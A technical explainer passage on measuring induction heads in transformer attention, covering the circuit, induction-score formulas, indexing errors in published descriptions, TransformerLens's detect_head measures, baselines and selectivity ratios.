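# Measuring induction, positional attention and attention sinks in transformer heads

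## Attention heads, induction and the patterns that resemble it

An induction head is a component of a transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language models) that continues repetitions in text. If token A is followed by token B (a token is a word or a piece of one) and A appears again later, the head makes the model more likely to predict B next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the first such heads, in two-layer models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) turned that description into a test that works on a model of any size. The test gives the model a block of random tokens repeated several times and averages the attention each head pays to the positions an induction head would attend to. Other kinds of head can also score high on this test, and most of the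 difficulty in measuring induction is in telling them apart from induction heads.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

A transformer keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for every position in its input. The vector begins as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) process every position separately. Attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the residual stream.

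For a query position i, a head computes a query vector q, and for every position j it computes a key vector k. The dot product of the two is a score for the pair. A softmax then turns the scores for position i into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$A[i,j] = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The matrix of these weights is the attention pattern, with one row per query position and one column per key position. The sum stops at i because the causal mask sets every score for a later position to minus infinity before the softmax. Without the mask, the model could read the tokens it has to predict. Each row must sum to 1, even when none of the positions available to the head contains useful information.

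The attention pattern describes only half of the head. If x is the residual stream entering the layer, the head's output at position i is the sum over j of A[i, j] times W_O W_V x_j, where W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues therefore split a head into a query-key circuit, which determines where it attends, and an output-value circuit, which determines how attending to a token changes the logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next token). The circuits use separate weights, so researchers can study them separately. In a one-layer model with twelve heads, a summary statistic on the output-value circuits indicated that ten of the heads copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's logit. Copying is therefore far too common to identify an induction head by itself, and the head must also attend to the right place.

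Transformers encode position in one of two main ways. With absolute encoding, the model adds a vector for the token's position to its embedding, so later heads can read and copy position like any other information in the residual stream. With rotary encoding, the model rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Their dot product then depends on the lag, i minus j, and no position vector is added to the residual stream.

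Rotary encodings and absolute encodings built from sine waves both let a head attend a fixed distance back, whatever the tokens are. Rotary encoding provides the relative distance directly. With the sine-wave encodings, Elhage and colleagues note that shifting by a fixed number of positions is a rotation, which the query-key weights can learn to apply. Their one-layer models tended to contain a few mainly positional heads, including one that attended to the present or previous token.

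### The induction circuit, step by step

Take a block of four tokens, A B C D, and repeat it once after a beginning-of-sequence token, BOS. The block length, or period P, is 4. (A letter on its own is a token here; A[i, j] with its indices remains the attention weight.)

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | BOS | A | B | C | D | A | B | C | D |

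The model has reached position 5, the second A, and should predict B. In the simplest circuit, two heads in different layers produce this prediction.

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. Position 2 now holds B together with a record that its predecessor was A. Position 3 holds C and a record of B, and so on along the sequence.
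2. The induction head, in a later layer, builds its keys from those records and its query from the current token. At position 5 the query encodes A, and position 2 is the only available position whose record matches. The weight in row 5 therefore concentrates on column 2.
3. The induction head's output-value circuit copies the token at position 2, which raises the logit of B.

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the output of the earlier head shapes the keys of the later one. A single ordinary attention layer cannot do this because it scores position 2 from the content there, which at that stage is just B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that B and the second A share no information at the start.

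Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that each head could learn to blend the key at every position with the key one position earlier, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models with these "smeared" keys learned to use earlier context in a way that ordinary one-layer models never do, and two-layer models learned to do so sooner than usual. This is fairly direct evidence that ordinary one-layer models fail to develop the ability because they lack the shifted key.

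The first D, at position 4, has no earlier D to match. Elhage and colleagues observed that in such cases an induction head attends to the first token and does nothing. A working induction head can therefore put most of its attention on the first token, BOS, for much of a text.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a partial test of how well this account describes real heads in a replication published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper. His group replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions and compared the increase in loss with that from removing the head. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule that attends to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens as well as one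 added another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's effect remained unexplained, even though two-layer models are about the simplest that can have an induction head.

Other circuits can produce the same attention pattern. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a "pointer-arithmetic" version in GPT-2, which uses absolute position encoding. In this version, the earlier head is a duplicate-token head, which attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token. It attends from the second A to the first A, at position 1, and copies its position vector. The induction head then shifts that vector forward by one position and attends to position 2.

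### Four places to attend from one query

Duplicate-token heads and previous-token heads also matter to the measurement because they, too, produce regular patterns on repeated text. For the query at position 5 of the toy sequence, four key positions each match a familiar attention rule.

| Key position | Token | Lag | Rule that leads there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B | 3 | Induction: the token after the earlier A |
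| 1 | A | 4 | Duplicate token: the earlier A itself |
| 4 | D | 1 | Previous token |
| 0 | BOS | 5 | Attention sink: a position that draws large attention although its content is of little use |

Suppose the weight in row 5, column 2 is 0.9. An induction head would produce that value, but so would a fixed-lag head that always attends three positions back, or a head that favours the token B wherever it occurs. A single weight measures only how much attention went to one position on one input, so it can't show which rule the head follows. That depends on what the head would have done if the tokens or their spacing had been different.

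Adding the other queries from the second copy is of limited help because the lag never changes. The induction targets for positions 6, 7 and 8 are positions 3, 4 and 5, so the lag is 3 each time. When a block of length P is repeated once, the lag is always P minus 1. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) shows this in a small trained model. On blocks of eight items repeated once, first-layer attention lay along the diagonal one step back, and second-layer attention in the second half of the sequence lay along the diagonal seven steps back. A head that always attended seven steps back would produce the same second diagonal. Shorter blocks create further overlaps, since with a period of 2 the induction target is also the previous token.

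A low weight is also ambiguous. If column 2 receives 0.2 and column 0 receives 0.75, the head may have little to do with induction, or it may be an induction head that puts most of its attention on BOS.

Off-by-one errors are also a risk, because the duplicate-token target and the induction target are adjacent. Even the defining texts get the target wrong in places. The formal definition in Olsson and colleagues has the head attend to earlier tokens that "were followed by" the current one, which for the query at position 5 would mean position 0 or 4. Their next sentence gives the intended target, the token that induction would suggest comes next. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a former Redwood Research researcher, describes the score as attention to the earlier A, which is the duplicate-token target.

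### Two definitions under one name

That essay's main complaint is about a larger ambiguity, which is whether induction heads are defined by mechanism or by behaviour. The 2021 paper explained them by a mechanism, the two-head circuit in a small model without MLP layers. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues studied models of up to 13 billion parameters, where nobody could trace the circuit through the weights, so they defined the heads by behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head counts if it shows *prefix matching*, which means it attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, and *copying*, which means its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Using random tokens prevents a head from succeeding by attending to words that would plausibly come next in ordinary prose. Both properties come in degrees, and Olsson and colleagues describe a continuum with a clear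 group of heads far above chance.

A head can pass the behavioural test for induction without using the two-head circuit, as the pointer-arithmetic heads in GPT-2 do. Yet writers often explain the circuit and then cite results about heads picked out by score, as though a high score showed that a head uses the circuit. Passing the test also doesn't show what a head mostly does. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found a head in layer 7 that, given a sentence in English, French and German, tracks the corresponding words across the three languages. On random tokens it scored 0.85 for prefix matching, where 1 would mean all of its attention was on the target, and 0.20 for copying, on a scale from -1 to 1. *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes another case, in a GPT-2 small circuit that predicts which person a sentence will name next. Two "name mover" heads and two induction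 heads play different parts in that circuit, but all four rank in the top tenth on both scores. The essay suggests that some heads do complicated things with natural text and fall back on induction when random tokens give them nothing else to use.

The same essay holds that a head with the two-head mechanism also has the behaviour. This seems right in principle, but a particular test can still miss the behaviour. Olsson and colleagues report that some heads that did prefix matching on real data got anomalously low scores when the test sequences had no start token.

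Researchers also disagree about whether copying needs a separate test. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a high prefix-matching score is enough, because copying ability is spread across nearly all heads and so distinguishes them poorly. The one-layer model, in which ten of the twelve heads copy, is consistent with this. But in models of more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching and *negatively* on copying. These heads attend where an induction head would but don't promote the token they find, so they are not induction heads under the 2022 definition. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that shaped them, also reports worse results from a probe of prefix matching alone than from one covering the whole head.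 Prefix matching is enough to identify candidates, but calling them induction heads also requires evidence about what they write.

### Why researchers count them

The count of induction heads matters because larger claims depend on it, especially claims about in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it receives more of a text. Olsson and colleagues measured that ability in 34 models as the gap in prediction loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, the gap jumped from under 0.15 nats (the natural-log unit of loss) to about 0.4 in a narrow window early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window. Based on this and other evidence, they argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. In small models, they also removed heads and saw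 the ability shrink. They did not do this in their large models, so the argument there relies on correlations with the prefix-matching score. If other kinds of heads also score highly, those correlations partly reflect something other than induction.

Recent work uses the scores to choose which heads to intervene on. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) disables heads in order of induction score and compares the damage with that from disabling random heads outside the top 300. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) blocks attention to the speech input in the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and measures the rise in transcription errors. Some heads will rank highest even in a model where no head does induction.

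*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) scored 192 heads in a model whose keys and values come from one compressed representation, and found five induction heads, all in layer 12. It proposes that the compression forces induction heads into a single layer, whereas in standard models they are spread over several. Because this hypothesis rests on only five heads, the evidence for it would be much weaker if one of them were a mislabelled positional head, or if the test had missed a real induction head in another layer.

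## Computing the induction score on repeated random tokens

Many claims rest on the induction score partly because it takes little compute to calculate. One run of the model on a test sequence gives the attention patterns of all its heads, so Olsson and colleagues could score heads at 200 points in the training of each small model and at 14 or 15 points in the training of each large one. They limited ablation to the small models because it needs a separate run for every head.

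### From random tokens to a score

The basic version of the test uses a block that appears twice.

1. Draw P tokens at random from the model's vocabulary.
2. Put BOS at position 0, the block at positions 1 to P, and the same block again at positions P + 1 to 2P.
3. Run the model and save the attention pattern A of every head.
4. For each query position i in the second copy, read the weight on position i - P + 1, which holds the token after the earlier occurrence. Average these P weights.
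5. Do the same with new random blocks and average the results.

For one sequence, the score of a head is

$$S = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=P+1}^{2P} A[i,\; i-P+1]$$

With the four-token block A B C D, the formula averages A[5, 2], A[6, 3], A[7, 4] and A[8, 5]. Weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2 would give a score of 0.7. Only the last query has its target in the second copy, because the token that followed the first D is the second A. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* leaves this query out and divides by P - 1. That would raise the score in this example to 0.87, but the choice makes almost no difference with the paper's 1,000-token blocks.

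An average hides how the attention varies between queries. A head that puts a weight of 0.3 on the target every time gets the same score as a head that puts all its attention there for three tokens in ten and none for the rest. The second pattern could occur, since Olsson and colleagues note that some induction heads may specialise in certain kinds of token. Saving the individual weights along with the average takes almost no extra effort.

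Random tokens remove the clues found in ordinary text, such as memorised phrases like "New York" or the grammatical pattern of a noun following "the". A random block has almost certainly never occurred in the training data, so the model's only evidence that B follows A is the block's first copy. A head could still get a high induction score by attending a fixed distance back, because the lag between copies is constant.

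Most designs also restrict which tokens can appear. Olsson and colleagues exclude the most common and least common tokens, without giving a reason. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, inserted repeated random spans into training data and drew them from the middle 90% of token numbers to avoid special and rare tokens. A token's number is a rough guide to its frequency because tokenisers such as GPT-2's build their vocabulary by merging frequent pairs first. A model has seen few examples of a rare token and may represent it poorly, so a head could fail to match it for reasons unrelated to induction. Very common tokens are probably excluded because a comma or "the" has so many successors in ordinary text that the model may learn to give its last occurrence little weight.

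A random draw can also pick the same token twice within a block. That token then has two different successors, and an induction head may divide its attention between them while the formula counts only one. The expected number of matching pairs in a block is about P(P - 1)/2V, where V is the number of tokens available. With V = 50,000, that is 0.02 pairs for a block of 50 and about 10 for a block of 1,000. Drawing tokens without replacement avoids the problem.

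### Published designs

Researchers have used quite different versions of this test under the same name. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) stays close to the original design but uses longer blocks and fewer sequences. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) places a pair A B at random in the first half of a 128-token sequence and a second A somewhere in the second half, then fills the remaining positions with other random tokens instead of repeating a block.

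| Work | Repeated material | Copies | Sequences | Tokens | BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Block of 25 | 4 | 10 | Random, without the most and least common | Yes |
| Crosbie and Shutova | Block of 50 | 4 | 5 | Random, without the 4% most and least common | Not stated |
| Hoogland and colleagues | One token, A | 2 | 10,000 | Random; A and B appear nowhere else | Yes |
| *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* | Block of 1,000 | 2 | Not stated | Commonly used tokens | Not stated |

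The number of sequences is a poor measure of how much data each design uses. Olsson and colleagues score 75 queries in each of ten sequences, for a total of 750 per head, and Crosbie and Shutova get the same total from five longer sequences. Hoogland and colleagues score one query in each of 10,000 sequences, at varying lags. Queries from the same sequence are also not independent, which affects how many sequences a study needs.

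With four copies, the formula for S is incomplete because it doesn't specify how to combine the weights on multiple targets. A query in the fourth copy, for example, has three earlier occurrences and so three correct targets. Suppose an ideal induction head always divides its attention evenly among the available targets. If the scorer sums the weights on all of each query's targets and then averages over queries, the head scores 1. If the scorer counts only the most recent target, the head gets 1, 1/2 and 1/3 in the second, third and fourth copies, which average to 0.61.

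A scorer could also average the attention weights over all individual targets. Each row of A sums to 1, so the three scored copies contain at most 3P of attention, spread over P + 2P + 3P = 6P targets, and no head can score above 0.5. Read literally, the descriptions in Olsson and colleagues and in Crosbie and Shutova both match this kind of average. But both papers report scores well above 0.5, so they must have combined the copies in some other way, most likely by adding up the weights on each query's targets.

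Crosbie and Shutova applied their version to Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. About 3% of the heads, or roughly 31 of 1,024, scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring heads were spread over various layers. The highest scores reached 0.98, so a few heads gave almost all their attention to the induction target on this input. Crosbie and Shutova call the score a proxy and add that identifying a true induction head requires checking its mechanism.

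### Three targets one position apart

Published descriptions of the score differ on which of three neighbouring positions the head should attend to. Each position corresponds to a different kind of head.

| Target named in the text | Lag when a block appears twice | Key position for query 5 of the toy sequence | Ideal head that scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token before the earlier occurrence | P + 1 | 0 (BOS) | Backward-copying head |
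| Earlier occurrence itself | P | 1 (A) | Duplicate-token head |
| Token after the earlier occurrence | P - 1 | 2 (B) | Induction head |

If the code mistakenly reads lag P instead of lag P - 1, an ideal duplicate-token head scores 1 and an ideal induction head scores 0. The output would still look normal, with a few heads near 1 and many near 0, but the high-scoring heads would be the wrong ones.

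Crosbie and Shutova correctly give the target as the token that directly followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. Olsson and colleagues instead give the token before that occurrence in the appendix that specifies their test, where they average attention to "the tokens that preceded the same token in earlier repeats". Elsewhere in the same appendix, they write that an induction head attends to "previous instances of the present token", which is the duplicate-token target. The paper's change log partly explains the confusion. The original text correctly had the head attend to tokens that "were preceded by" the current token, meaning the tokens right after its earlier occurrences. In September 2022, Olsson and colleagues "corrected" this to the opposite. A comment by Tom Lieberum, published with the paper, correctly has the head attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence.

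The error is almost certainly in the wording, not the measurements. Olsson and colleagues compared their score with a measure computed mainly from the weights. For each head, they combined its query-key weights with the output-value weights of heads in earlier layers, giving more weight to earlier heads that attended mostly to the previous token in an example text. They then took the trace of the resulting matrix. A large positive trace means that the head favours positions where a previous-token head has recorded the current token, which are the positions just after its earlier occurrences. In small attention-only models, the trace correlated well with the score from repeated random tokens, which would be unexpected if the score measured attention to the position before each occurrence.

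Sabry and Belz provide further evidence by scoring forward and backward copying separately. Forward copying continues a span in its original order, so it needs the token after the current token's earlier occurrence, while backward copying reproduces the span in reverse and needs the token before it. In models of 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, the strongest forward scores were close to 1. No backward score exceeded about 0.04 at any size, and adding reversed spans to the training data did not raise them much. If Olsson and colleagues had measured what their appendix describes, they would probably have found almost no heads with high scores.

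Hoogland and colleagues describe their score as attention from the second A to the first A, which would pick out duplicate-token heads. In their two-layer model, the score rose for two second-layer heads between training steps 8,500 and 17,000. The weights of these heads also showed a growing connection to previous-token heads in the first layer, and the model got better at in-context learning over the same period. Unlike a duplicate-token head, an induction head needs that connection, so the two heads are probably induction heads and the description probably contains an error. New code written from the description would still measure attention to the wrong token.

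Indexing errors can also affect only part of the average. Averaging the whole diagonal of A at lag P - 1 is convenient, but that diagonal has P + 2 entries, and the two extra ones come from queries in the first copy. One of these is the attention from position P - 1 to BOS, so a head that always attends to BOS would score 1/(P + 2) without ever attending to an induction target. This score is only 0.02 for a block of 50 tokens but 0.17 for the toy block of four.

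A separator between the copies increases every lag by one. Sabry and Belz's training snippets consist of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens. The space makes the induction lag 20 instead of 19, so P in the formula has to be 21, the distance from a token to its copy, not 20, the length of the span. At the last query, the token after the earlier occurrence is the space.

The easiest way to catch all of these errors is to test the scoring code on artificial attention patterns before using it on a model. A matrix with a 1 at every induction target should score exactly 1. Matrices for an ideal duplicate-token head, an ideal previous-token head, and a head with all its attention on BOS should score 0. A nonzero score in the BOS case would reveal the diagonal shortcut.

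### What detect_head computes

TransformerLens, an open-source library for examining the internals of language models, has a function for this called detect_head. It compares each head's attention pattern with a detection pattern D, a matrix of the same size that marks where an ideal head would attend. For induction heads, the source code reproduced in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) builds D from the tokens. It marks every earlier occurrence of each token, then shifts all the marks one column to the right, to the token after each occurrence, which is where an induction head should attend.

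The function offers two measures of how well A fits D. The documentation, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module*, recommends "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for more precise work. The default is "mul":

$$\text{mul} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A[i,j]\,D[i,j]}{\sum_{i,j} A[i,j]}$$

This is the share of the head's total attention that goes to the marked positions. The total includes every row of A, even rows in which D has no marks. On a block that appears twice, the BOS row and the P rows of the first copy have nothing to match. Each row sums to 1, so the denominator is 2P + 1, while an ideal induction head can contribute at most P to the numerator. Its score is therefore

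$$\frac{P}{2P+1}$$

With two copies of a 50-token block, an ideal head scores 50/101, or 0.495. The score falls short of 1 only because the head attends elsewhere during the first copy, where there is nothing to repeat. Adding copies raises the maximum score, because the first copy then makes up less of the sequence. With four copies, an ideal head scores 150/201, or 0.75.

The "abs" measure takes the absolute difference between A and D at every position, adds up the differences, divides by the number of rows and subtracts the result from 1. On a block that appears twice, it has the same ceiling of P/(2P + 1). It also ranks the heads in the same order as "mul", because in this case

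$$\text{abs} = 2\,\text{mul} - \frac{P}{2P+1}$$

So on the basic test the supposedly more precise measure adds no information. It fails on four copies because D has two marks in each row of the third copy and three in each row of the fourth, while a row of attention sums to only 1 and can't match them all. After the mismatches are added up, an ideal induction head scores 0, and a head that misses every target scores about -1.49 for blocks of 50, outside the documented range of -1 to 1. Users can supply their own detection pattern with the marks in each row scaled to sum to 1. This fixes the problem for a head that divides its attention evenly, but gives a lower score to one that attends only to the most recent copy.

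The options exclude_bos and exclude_current_token leave out attention to BOS and to the query's own position. Both are off by default, and with "mul" they change both the numerator and the denominator. They have no effect in the common case where a user passes a list of prompts and asks for a built-in pattern by name. TransformerLens then scores each prompt in a separate call and averages the results, but it doesn't pass the user's other settings to those calls. A request for "abs" with BOS excluded therefore returns "mul" with BOS included, without a warning.

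The function also takes text instead of token numbers, so a user has to convert a random block to text, which the function then tokenizes again. Neighbouring tokens can merge, so the model may receive a different block from the one the user drew. The detection pattern remains correct because the function builds it from the new tokens, but P may have changed.

### Why thresholds do not carry over

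Studies often report how many heads score above a threshold, such as the 0.3 that Crosbie and Shutova use to describe Llama-3-8B. A threshold is meaningful only for a particular scoring rule. On a block of 50 tokens that appears twice, a "mul" score of 0.3 from detect_head corresponds to S = 0.61, and a head with S = 0.3 gets a "mul" score of only 0.15. A researcher who took the 0.3 threshold from a paper that averages over the second copy and applied it to detect_head would therefore require twice as much attention to the target.

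Even with the same scoring rule, the induction score depends on the input. In a longer sequence, a head has more positions to attend to, so less attention falls on any one of them by chance. Olsson and colleagues found that omitting the start token can lower the scores of real induction heads. Block length also matters for heads that match more than one preceding token, which they report seeing often. The block's first token, A, follows BOS in the first copy but follows the block's last token in the second, so such a head finds only a partial match there. This affects one query in 25 for a block of 25 tokens and one in 1,000 for a block of 1,000.

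Two studies of closely related models report very different induction scores. If 97% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score below 0.3 and none scores above 0.98, the average over all heads is at most about 0.32, and probably far lower. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* reports an average of 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and finds that most heads have similar scores. A threshold of 0.3 would select about 31 heads in Llama-3-8B and probably most of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B.

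The change of model version seems unlikely to explain this. The blocks of 1,000 tokens don't explain it either, since a longer sequence should make it harder for an ordinary head to put a third of its attention on one position. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* uses the standard formula, except that it omits the last query, and does not explain the high average. An undocumented step in the computation may be responsible. The two sets of scores are not comparable until someone runs both designs on the same model.

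Scores also vary with model size, even when the measurement design is the same. Olsson and colleagues found a sharper distribution of scores in their small models than in their large ones. In Sabry and Belz's models, the highest forward score was close to 1 at 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters but well below 0.5 at 1 billion. By a threshold of 0.5, the largest model would appear to have no induction heads, although removing its top-scoring heads hurt performance more than removing random ones. Sabry and Belz speculate that a wider model, with 24 heads per layer instead of 16, may spread the same work over more heads. Their scores may not be plain averages of attention, however, because they count how many of their selected heads have a positive score, and every head would have one if the score were an average of softmax weights, which are always positive.

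Selecting heads by rank avoids the problem of units, because multiplying all the scores by a constant, as "mul" does on a block that appears twice, doesn't change which heads are selected. Crosbie and Shutova choose heads for ablation this way, taking the top 1% and 3%, or about 10 and 31 heads in Llama-3-8B. But ranking fixes the number of heads in advance, regardless of how many do induction. Sabry and Belz take the top 2% of each layer, with a minimum of one head. Since their layers have at most 24 heads, this always selects exactly one per layer, even in layers where no head does induction.

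## Baselines for a head that does no induction

An induction score of 0.05 could come from a weak induction head or from a head that does no induction. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so some attention may fall on the induction targets even without induction. Interpreting a score therefore requires an estimate of what the head would have scored without doing any induction, which depends on what the head does instead.

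### What even attention would score

The simplest assumption is that the head attends equally to every position available to it. With BOS at position 0, the query at position i can attend to i + 1 positions, so each gets a weight of 1/(i + 1). Averaging over the second copy gives the uniform baseline:

$$U = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=P+1}^{2P}\frac{1}{i+1}$$

For a block of 50 tokens, the queries are at positions 51 to 100. The terms run from 1/52 to 1/101 and add up to 0.678, so U is 0.0136. For long blocks the sum approaches the natural logarithm of 2, which makes U roughly 0.69/P. The baseline is 0.136 for the toy block of four tokens, 0.027 for a block of 25 and 0.0007 for a block of 1,000.

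*Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* uses almost exactly the 50-token design, with BOS, tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary and 40 sequences. It leaves out the last query, but the baseline still rounds to 0.0136. Using four copies of the block also changes the baseline little. If the score sums the attention weights on all of a query's targets, uniform attention gets 0.0156, so Crosbie and Shutova's threshold of 0.3 is about 19 times as high.

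Block length matters much more. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* reports an average score of 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, nearly 500 times the uniform baseline for the paper's 1,000-token blocks. This is another reason to doubt that the score is a plain average of attention weights.

Few heads attend evenly, though, so a head that does no induction can score well above or below U. With a 50-token block, the induction target is 49 positions back. A head that divides its attention equally among the 50 most recent positions, including its own, therefore scores 0.02, but it would score 0 if its window were one position shorter. A fixed-lag head that always attends 49 positions back scores 1. U gives the scale of the score, but comparing a score with U can't show whether the head does induction.

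### Removing the repetition

The most direct way to control for positional habits is to measure the same index pairs on a control batch without repetition. For each test sequence BOS, R, R, where R is a random block, the researcher builds a control sequence BOS, R', R, where R' is a new random block that shares no tokens with R. The query tokens and their positions are the same in both sequences, but in the control no query token appears earlier in the sequence.

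For the toy block, the control could be BOS E F G H A B C D. The query at position 5 is still A, and column 2 now holds F instead of B. A head that always attends three positions back gives column 2 the same weight as before. An induction head finds no match and would typically attend to BOS. The content contrast is the difference between the two averages:

$$C = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=P+1}^{2P}\left(A_{\text{rep}}[i,\,i-P+1] - A_{\text{ctrl}}[i,\,i-P+1]\right)$$

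The researcher averages C over many pairs of sequences, as with the score. Otherwise a head that favours the token B could appear to respond to the repetition.

| Head | Repeated batch | Control batch | Content contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal induction head | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed-lag head at lag P - 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even attention, P = 50 | 0.0136 | 0.0136 | 0 |
| Strong positional habit, helped by a match | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
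| Little positional habit, strong response to a match | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

Researchers should report both averages along with their difference, because two heads can have the same contrast but respond to a match with different strength, as in the last two rows. Raising one position's score by s before the softmax multiplies the odds of attending there by e to the power s, if the other scores stay the same. If we treat the averages as single weights, the first head's odds rise from 1.5 to 19, which takes a score increase of about 2.5. The second head's odds rise from about 0.01 to 0.56, which takes an increase of about 4. The first head's weight had less room to grow because it was already high.

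A positive contrast shows that the head attends more to these positions when the text repeats, but this still doesn't prove induction. A head could do the same by switching to a fixed lag whenever it detects repetition. Varying the period between sequences would distinguish such a head from an induction head.

### Random targets, untrained models and matched lengths

Three other baselines answer narrower questions than the control batch does.

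| Baseline | Explanation it removes | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same index pairs without repetition | The head favours certain lags or positions | The head responds to repetition in some way other than induction |
| Random target positions | The head spreads its attention so widely that every position gets a share | The head attends at a fixed lag |
| Untrained model of the same architecture | The architecture or the scoring code produces the score | Training produced a positional head or a sink |
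| Sequences of the same length | The number of available positions changed the score | The head has a habit that doesn't depend on length |

The random-target baseline keeps the repeated batch but replaces each induction target with a randomly chosen earlier position. If every position from 0 to the query position i is equally likely to be chosen, the expected attention weight on the target is 1/(i + 1) for every head, because each row of attention weights sums to 1. The mean of this baseline therefore equals the uniform baseline and adds no information about the head.

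Heads differ in how much their attention weights vary across the random targets. A diffuse head gives all the targets similar weights, while a sharp head gives a few of them large weights and the rest almost nothing. Comparing against a high percentile of the random draws therefore provides information that the mean doesn't. Leaving BOS out of the draw also changes the mean to (1 - A[i, 0])/i, which shrinks as the head puts more attention on BOS.

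An untrained model shows what the architecture and the scoring code produce by themselves. Such controls have exposed problems with other interpretability measures. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features, on Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and used a language model to score how interpretable the features were. Trained models and models with randomised weights got similar scores, whereas a trained model given random token embeddings scored near chance. A high score was therefore poor evidence that the features reflected anything the model had learned.

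*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a hypothesis test. A researcher computes the same statistic on the trained model and on B randomised ones, then calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised models that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

With 19 randomised models the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and with 99 it is 0.01. The statistic could be the highest induction score of any head in the model. The paper lists other ways to build the null models, including using partly trained checkpoints, reinitialising only some blocks and shuffling labels.

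An untrained model is a weak baseline for the induction score. Its heads spread their attention widely, so they should score near the uniform baseline, and a fixed-lag head in the trained model would outscore them as easily as an induction head would. An untrained model also lacks attention sinks. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, classified the heads of Pythia 1B at ten points in training. No head counted as a first-token head when training was one step in, but most did by the end. The untrained control is mainly useful for catching bugs and artefacts of the architecture.

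A study that compares two conditions must match their lengths. Going from blocks of 25 to blocks of 50 halves the uniform baseline, so a diffuse head's score drops by half even though the head hasn't changed. A researcher can avoid this by fixing the total length and the query positions, then filling the unused positions with tokens that aren't part of the repetition.

### Ratios and their denominators

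Many studies divide by a baseline instead of subtracting it. The induction score in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) divides by all of the head's attention, as the "mul" measure in detect_head does, so the score can't exceed 1. Selectivity divides by attention to other positions, which can be extremely small.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses selectivity to sort heads into six classes, among them induction, previous-token and first-token heads. The test for induction uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each with a random pair A B somewhere in the middle and a second A at the end. The paper gives the formula

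$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

where T is the number of tokens in the context and k is the number of target positions. A head joins a class if its selectivity there is its highest and exceeds 30. Membership of the induction circuit requires 50, and the previous-token circuit requires 100.

With 256 tokens and one target, the formula multiplies the attention weight by 255, so no head can exceed 255. A selectivity of 50 means that 20% of the attention goes to the target. Xu reports a selectivity of 27,776 for a previous-token head in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, which would require a context of more than 27,000 tokens under the printed formula. The best induction head in the same model has a selectivity of 681, and a previous-token head in Pythia 1B reaches 98 million.

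The calculation must therefore have used a different denominator, most likely the head's measured attention to other positions. For an experiment on a 51-million-parameter model, the same paper lists such a measured baseline for each head, between 0.003 and 0.004, and divides by it. Xu also reports that baseline attention in early checkpoints of Pythia 1B was too small for 16-bit numbers, which made the ratios undefined. A constant baseline of 1/255, or about 0.004, would not have caused this, because it is tens of thousands of times larger than the smallest positive number in that format. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) again describes selectivity as attention to the target relative to a "uniform-other baseline", but does not make clear how to compute that baseline.

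The choice of denominator matters most for heads with a sink. Suppose a head gives a share a of its attention to the target and a share b to BOS, and the baseline is the mean over the remaining T - 2 positions. Selectivity is then

$$\frac{a\,(T-2)}{1-a-b}$$

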